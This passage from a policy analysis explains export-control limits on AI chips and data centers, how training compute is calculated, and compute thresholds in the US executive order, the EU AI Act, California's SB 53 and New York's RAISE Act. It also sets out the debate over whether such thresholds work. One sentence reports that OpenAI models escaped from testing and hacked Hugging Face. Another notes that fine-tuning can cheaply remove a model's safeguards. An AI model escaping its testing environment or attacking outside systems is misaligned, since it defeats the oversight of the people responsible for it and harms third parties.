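The link condition has in effect returned in another form. In 2022 the rule did not cover a chip with a slower link, and now two data centers' totals can be counted separately if no link joins them. BIS no longer sets a speed, and whether facilities work "as a unified whole" is a matter of judgment. This makes it harder to design a network that falls just outside the definition, but also harder for an honest operator to know whether its facilities meet it.

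### Objections and early effects

The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so in early December industry had yet to file most of its formal objections. Morrison Foerster identified the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise. It also called some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", which matters to operators that had relied on the 2009 opinion. Exporters have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns a data center's customers, which takes much more work than looking up a chip's TPP.

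Before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had lobbied Trump to keep controls loose, TechSpot reported, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. The government was also divided. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

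The market reacted within days. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s originally meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had given the rule as its reason. Data centers in Asia were also trying to rent spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices had dipped. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cited reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

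Some operators chose to sell their chips instead of dividing their capacity. It is hard to tell how much the 12 million limit influenced that choice, because the rule's license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries applies to most shipments, whatever the size of the data center. Neither measure can control smuggled chips once they are in China, and Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. They also note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

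## Thresholds on training compute and what they owe to the chip rules

The hardware limits in the export rules measure how much a chip or a data center can compute per second. Other laws count training compute, the total number of operations used to train one AI model, however long training takes. In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car travels. By the same analogy, a chip's performance is the car's speed.

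### Two ways to calculate training compute

A developer can work out training compute from the model or from the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Both formulas can be applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained the model, which has 405 billion parameters, on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The training took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so they must have averaged about 33 percent of their peak.

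Whether a law applies to a model can depend on whether training compute is counted at the chips' theoretical peak or as the operations actually performed. The export rules rate a chip at its theoretical maximum, and if lawmakers had counted training compute the same way, Llama would have exceeded 10^26 operations. The laws count the operations used in training, which put Llama at about a third of that level. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a simplified example in which one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, assuming it always runs at full speed. At 40 percent of peak, the total would be about 7.5 × 10^19.

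The hardware formula also shows why limiting chips does not directly limit training compute. The October 2022 rule restricted peak speed, only one of the four terms, and a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them or running them longer. A chip at the rule's processing threshold performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. At 40 percent of peak speed, one such chip would need about 26,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, but 100,000 would need just over three months.

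The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) weights operations by bit length when it rates chips, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Laws on training compute count each as one operation. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may therefore halve the training time, but the run still counts the same toward the legal threshold.

The two formulas can give different totals for the same model. Some developers, including DeepSeek, save memory by recalculating intermediate results. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A training run of 8 × 10^25 operations by the first formula would then be about 1.07 × 10^26 when counted from the hardware. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there was no standard method in 2024, but consider the details unimportant because the compute used in the largest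 training runs was growing about fourfold each year. That is reasonable for most models, but the choice of method matters for a model close to a threshold.

Lawmakers also have to decide which stages of training count. Developers usually start with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, and then use less computing to fine-tune it for particular tasks or behavior. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. The recitals of the European Union's AI Act, which explain how to read the law, also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. This broader count has become more important since 2024, as developers have put much more computing into reinforcement learning after pre-training.

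### The laws and their numbers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Pistillo and colleagues call it the "first living example" of a compute threshold. According to the Federal Register (2023), companies had to tell the government about their plans to train a model above that threshold, who held its weights (the model's learned values), and how they protected the weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. The duty applied to any company that showed an intent to develop such a model, so the government could learn about a model before training began.

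The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. At 40 percent of peak, 256 H100s can perform that many in 11 or 12 days, which costs about $140,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. University laboratories could therefore reach the threshold, as well as large companies. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold suited biology at all. Data quality matters more for specialized biological models, and researchers know less about how these models' abilities grow with compute.

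The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test and secure the model, reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does, based on other criteria such as how many people use it.

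In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a 10^26 threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but requires much less of developers. It took effect in January 2026. SB 53 counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. Developers of models above 10^26 must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

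New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted its own law on frontier AI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

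| Law | Training compute | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 with mainly biological data | Report training plans, security and test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
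| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| ECCN 4E091 | 10^26 or more | Get a license to export the model's weights | BIS created it in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026 |

In August, during SB 53's first year, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted the state to toughen the law, which the company had originally opposed. OpenAI's own models had escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California was still deciding how to implement the law in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argued that the state's choices would affect AI governance well beyond California.

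### The export control on model weights

In January 2025 BIS added a training-compute threshold to the export rules themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited how many chips each country could buy, created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of advanced AI models. Sending the weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations to any country required a license, and BIS expected to refuse applications for most destinations. A company could still let foreign customers use the model over the internet without sending them the weights.

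The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. Models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, would make activities that threaten national security significantly easier. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if they became available.

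The control left out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Companies could also train an open-weight model further, using up to 2 × 10^25 additional operations or 25 percent of its original training compute, whichever was higher. The allowance was therefore 2 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 4 × 10^25, and 5 × 10^25 for one trained with 2 × 10^26.

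BIS also exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best open one. It reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when an open one at least as good was free. If someone published a model as good as a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold for closed models would in effect rise to that level.

The chip and model controls in this rule depended on each other. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to weights by treating a data center abroad as a factory and the model as its product. If the data center used chips covered by ECCN 3A090, US law applied to the weights even when a foreign company had trained the model. The chip thresholds therefore determined which foreign models BIS could control. A model trained abroad entirely on H20s would apparently have been outside BIS's control, because the H20 fell below the 3A090 limits. At 40 percent of peak,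 100,000 H20s could perform 10^26 operations in about six and a half months, although BIS thought nobody could reach that total without advanced chips.

The limit on training compute in turn became part of the conditions for buying hardware. Some buyers in allied countries had to certify, among other things, that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by 4E091.

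BIS never enforced the control on weights, ECCN 4E091, and Morrison Foerster lists it among the provisions BIS removed on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security document that removed it, also introduced a limit of 12 million TPP on data centers serving Chinese companies. BIS thereby went back to measuring hardware, and it called the limit a "logical extension of existing controls" on chips.

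### Did the chip rule lead to the training thresholds?

The timing makes a connection plausible. Biden signed his order less than thirteen months after BIS released the October 2022 rule, and thirteen days after BIS released the rule that replaced the 2022 chip thresholds.

The chip rules and the compute thresholds also involved the same parts of the government. Biden's order assigned the Commerce Department to collect the reports, and BIS wrote the proposed reporting rule in 2024. The order told the department to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence when it defined the technical conditions. BIS names the same three departments and the intelligence community as partners on the 2025 rule. Officials who worked on AI chips were therefore well placed to influence how the government measured AI models. This overlap makes an exchange of ideas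 likely, but it does not show who proposed 10^26 or why.

The closest resemblance is in a less familiar part of the order. Biden wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a model counted only if it met both of these conditions:

- its training required more than 10^26 operations
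- the training took place on a cluster that met the order's separate trigger for reporting clusters, which covered both computing speed and networking

Like the 2022 chip rule, this definition combined a threshold for computing speed with one for link speed, and it had a similar weakness. A foreign customer could have rented 50,000 H100s, about half the number needed to meet the cluster threshold. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would have performed 10^26 operations in about 58 days, but the cloud company would not have had to report the model because the cluster was too small. The order's main reporting requirement for developers did not have this gap because it depended only on training compute.

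The shared units are weaker evidence that the training thresholds drew on the chip rules. Both the chip rule and the order count integer and floating-point operations, but so would almost any measure of computing. Officials adapting the chip formula to AI models would probably have kept its most distinctive feature, the weighting by bit length, but none of the training thresholds uses it.

The legal powers and aims also differ. BIS restricts exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its chip rule was meant to keep advanced computing from China's military. Biden based his main reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The requirement applied to American companies training models at home, which had to provide information but did not need permission. The EU and the states have no role in US export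 controls. Their laws are meant to protect the public from dangerous models, whoever trains them.

Researchers were also measuring training compute before BIS wrote the chip rule. Pistillo and colleagues cite work from 2018 that used OpenAI's data to project how long training compute could keep growing. In 2020, researchers published scaling laws, formulas that relate training compute to a model's prediction error. Heim and Koessler recommend a calculation method that Sevilla and colleagues set out in 2022. They also cite 2020 work by Brundage and colleagues on ways for outsiders to check AI developers' claims, including claims about computing power. The unit of measurement and the main argument for using it were therefore available without the chip rule.

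Governments outside the United States also took up the idea. Heim and Koessler describe an early draft of a Chinese AI law that listed training compute as one sign of "critical AI" that needs stricter safety measures. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also notes that a group of influential Chinese scholars supports compute thresholds. Both countries probably drew on the same research, since China was unlikely to model its proposals on American export controls.

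Compute thresholds for AI models also influenced export controls. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) lists bills on export controls among the policies they had influenced. ECCN 4E091 was a clear case, because BIS used the number that Biden had adopted in 2023 for regulating AI models.

The executive order is the most likely source of the threshold in the state laws, since both use the same number. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener attributed the main additions to SB 53 to a working group that Newsom had convened.

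The evidence that the order's 10^26 threshold came directly from the chip rule is weak. The order's section on reporting gives no reason for choosing that figure, and when BIS defended it in 2025, the agency referred to the models then available, not to the chip thresholds. An account by someone who drafted the order could show that the chip rule was a model for it, but the published texts do not. The texts do show that the chip rule gave BIS experience with regulating AI through computing power, which probably made BIS an obvious agency to collect the order's reports.

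### How developers can stay below a training threshold

A chip's specifications are public and hardly change after it is sold, but training compute is not visible in the finished model, so regulators depend mainly on what the developer reports. They can check a report against the number of chips and the length of the training run. Heim and Koessler suggest that cloud companies could help verify reports without seeing the model or its data, although this does not work for developers that own their data centers.

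Developers also have less reason to stay below the threshold than Nvidia had. Nvidia kept a market worth billions of dollars by reducing its chips' link speed. A developer that cuts training compute usually gets a worse model, and under SB 53 it mainly avoids having to publish documents and report incidents. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million. At their price of $1.80 per hour for an H100, that estimate requires the chips to run at about 72 percent of their 16-bit peak. At 40 percent, the cost would be about $126 million. A company that can spend that much on one run is unlikely to weaken its model to avoid these duties, so there should be much less bunching just below 10^26 than there was below the chip thresholds.

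Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another incentive to use less compute, as export controls do for Chinese companies. Both seem to have that effect, but export controls are a much stronger incentive, because a developer that cannot buy enough chips has to be efficient, while one that faces a reporting duty can use the compute and file the report.

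A developer that wants to avoid a threshold could use distillation, training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher but need less than 10^25 operations. For example, training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Generating 1 trillion of those tokens with a 500-billion-parameter teacher, at two operations per parameter per token, adds another 10^24. The total is 2.8 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, even though the EU counts the generation of synthetic data.

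The European Commission could still classify a distilled model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, as Fenwick notes. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more directly, by also covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Fine-tuning is a problem because a small amount of computing can make a model much more dangerous. In notes on the executive order for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre (2023) wrote that people can often modify a trained model to remove its safeguards for a few hundred dollars. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can match the effect of a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A model pre-trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like one pre-trained with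 10^26, even though its official compute total had barely changed.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when the model runs, for example by having it reason at greater length or write several answers and choose the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that current thresholds miss this entirely. Chip limits do not have this gap, because developers need chips to run models as well as to train them, but the limits can still restrict the two uses to very different degrees, as the H20 showed.

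### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that training compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds based on it are "shortsighted and likely to fail". Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, become worse as models grow, but they already occur far below 10^25. Better data and training methods also let small models do what only large ones could before. She noted in July 2024 that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. BIS gave reasons for 10^26 in January 2025.

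Hooker's examples include Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but was easily outperformed by Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. This comparison weakens the case for compute thresholds less than the parameter counts suggest, because training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion. The first formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so Falcon had more than 22 times the parameters but only about five times the training compute. The weaker model still used more compute, so Hooker is right that the relationship between compute and performance is loose.

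She also doubts that anyone can predict what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do. If so, regulators can't know where to put a threshold. One set too low would make them examine many harmless models, and one set too high would have no effect. She adds that poorly defined measurements invite manipulation, and cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. She was writing about models, but the chips Nvidia made for China are a good example of that problem.

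Heim and Koessler accept much of this. In their account, compute predicts a model's error rate, the error rate predicts its capabilities, and its capabilities predict its risk. Each step is imperfect, so compute is "only a very crude proxy" for risk. But they think Hooker misunderstands what a threshold is for. In their view, it should act as an initial filter that picks out the few models worth examining, which regulators can then test to decide what precautions they need.

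For that purpose, a measure has to be easy to calculate and available early. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Training compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold doesn't apply to small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler compare a compute threshold to the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks. A large number of users is a reason to examine a platform, even though it doesn't prove that the platform is harmful.

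Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. A threshold can therefore identify the leading models even if compute ranks the others badly, as when a small model beats a larger one. This argument works better for unknown dangers than for known ones, since developers can later reproduce a dangerous capability with less compute.

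The disagreement therefore depends largely on what happens to a model above the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only requirements that cost little to meet and can be reversed, while stricter ones need a better measure or a threshold high enough to affect only a few companies. SB 53 and the executive order fit this principle fairly well. The EU Act requires more but lets developers contest the result. ECCN 4E091 fits the principle badly, because BIS expected to deny most applications on the basis of training compute. By the same principle, link speed was too crude a measure for the 2022 chip rule, which nearly banned sales to China.

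Experience since 2024 has strengthened Hooker's case that compute thresholds can miss capable models. Heim and Koessler call training compute difficult to circumvent, because using less of it with the same methods makes a model worse. They treat better methods as natural progress rather than evasion. But DeepSeek-V3 matched leading American models with less training compute than the EU threshold, so a filter based only on compute would have missed it, whether or not its developers intended that.

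### More models above the line, and more capable ones below it

A fixed training threshold covers more models over time. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, no company had officially reported a model above 10^26. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had been officially reported above 10^25, and outside estimates put a few others above it, including GPT-4. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with both counts rising faster each year. These are median forecasts from April 2025, so they don't account for later changes in how developers train models.

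Models below the threshold also become more capable over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations three years later using one sixteenth of the compute, or about 6 × 10^24 operations. A model as capable as those Biden's 2023 order was meant to cover could now fall below even the EU's lower threshold.

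Time affects fixed chip thresholds differently from fixed training compute thresholds. A chip just below the limit gets no faster, so a government has reason to leave the limit unchanged if it wants to keep a rival behind, but not if it wants to find dangerous models.

It isn't obvious whether a training threshold should be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler would lower it if efficient methods made smaller models dangerous, and raise it if models above it turned out to be safe or if too many small companies had to comply. They also note that the EU Act defines high-impact models by comparison with the most advanced ones, which suggests that the threshold should rise as those models advance.

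Different bodies are responsible for reviewing or updating each threshold. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update the order's technical conditions regularly, but the order did not last long enough for that. The European Commission can change the EU threshold through delegated acts, which are regulations it adopts under powers the AI Act gives it. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 each year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature.

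Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a top percentage of the models released each year. She would also combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. A percentage threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it would cover some models even in a year when none was dangerous. Developers also couldn't be sure before training whether a model would be covered, because that would depend on what their competitors released. BIS's exemption for closed models no better than the best open one also adjusted automatically and had a similar drawback, since a company might need a license one month and not the next because a competitor had published its weights.
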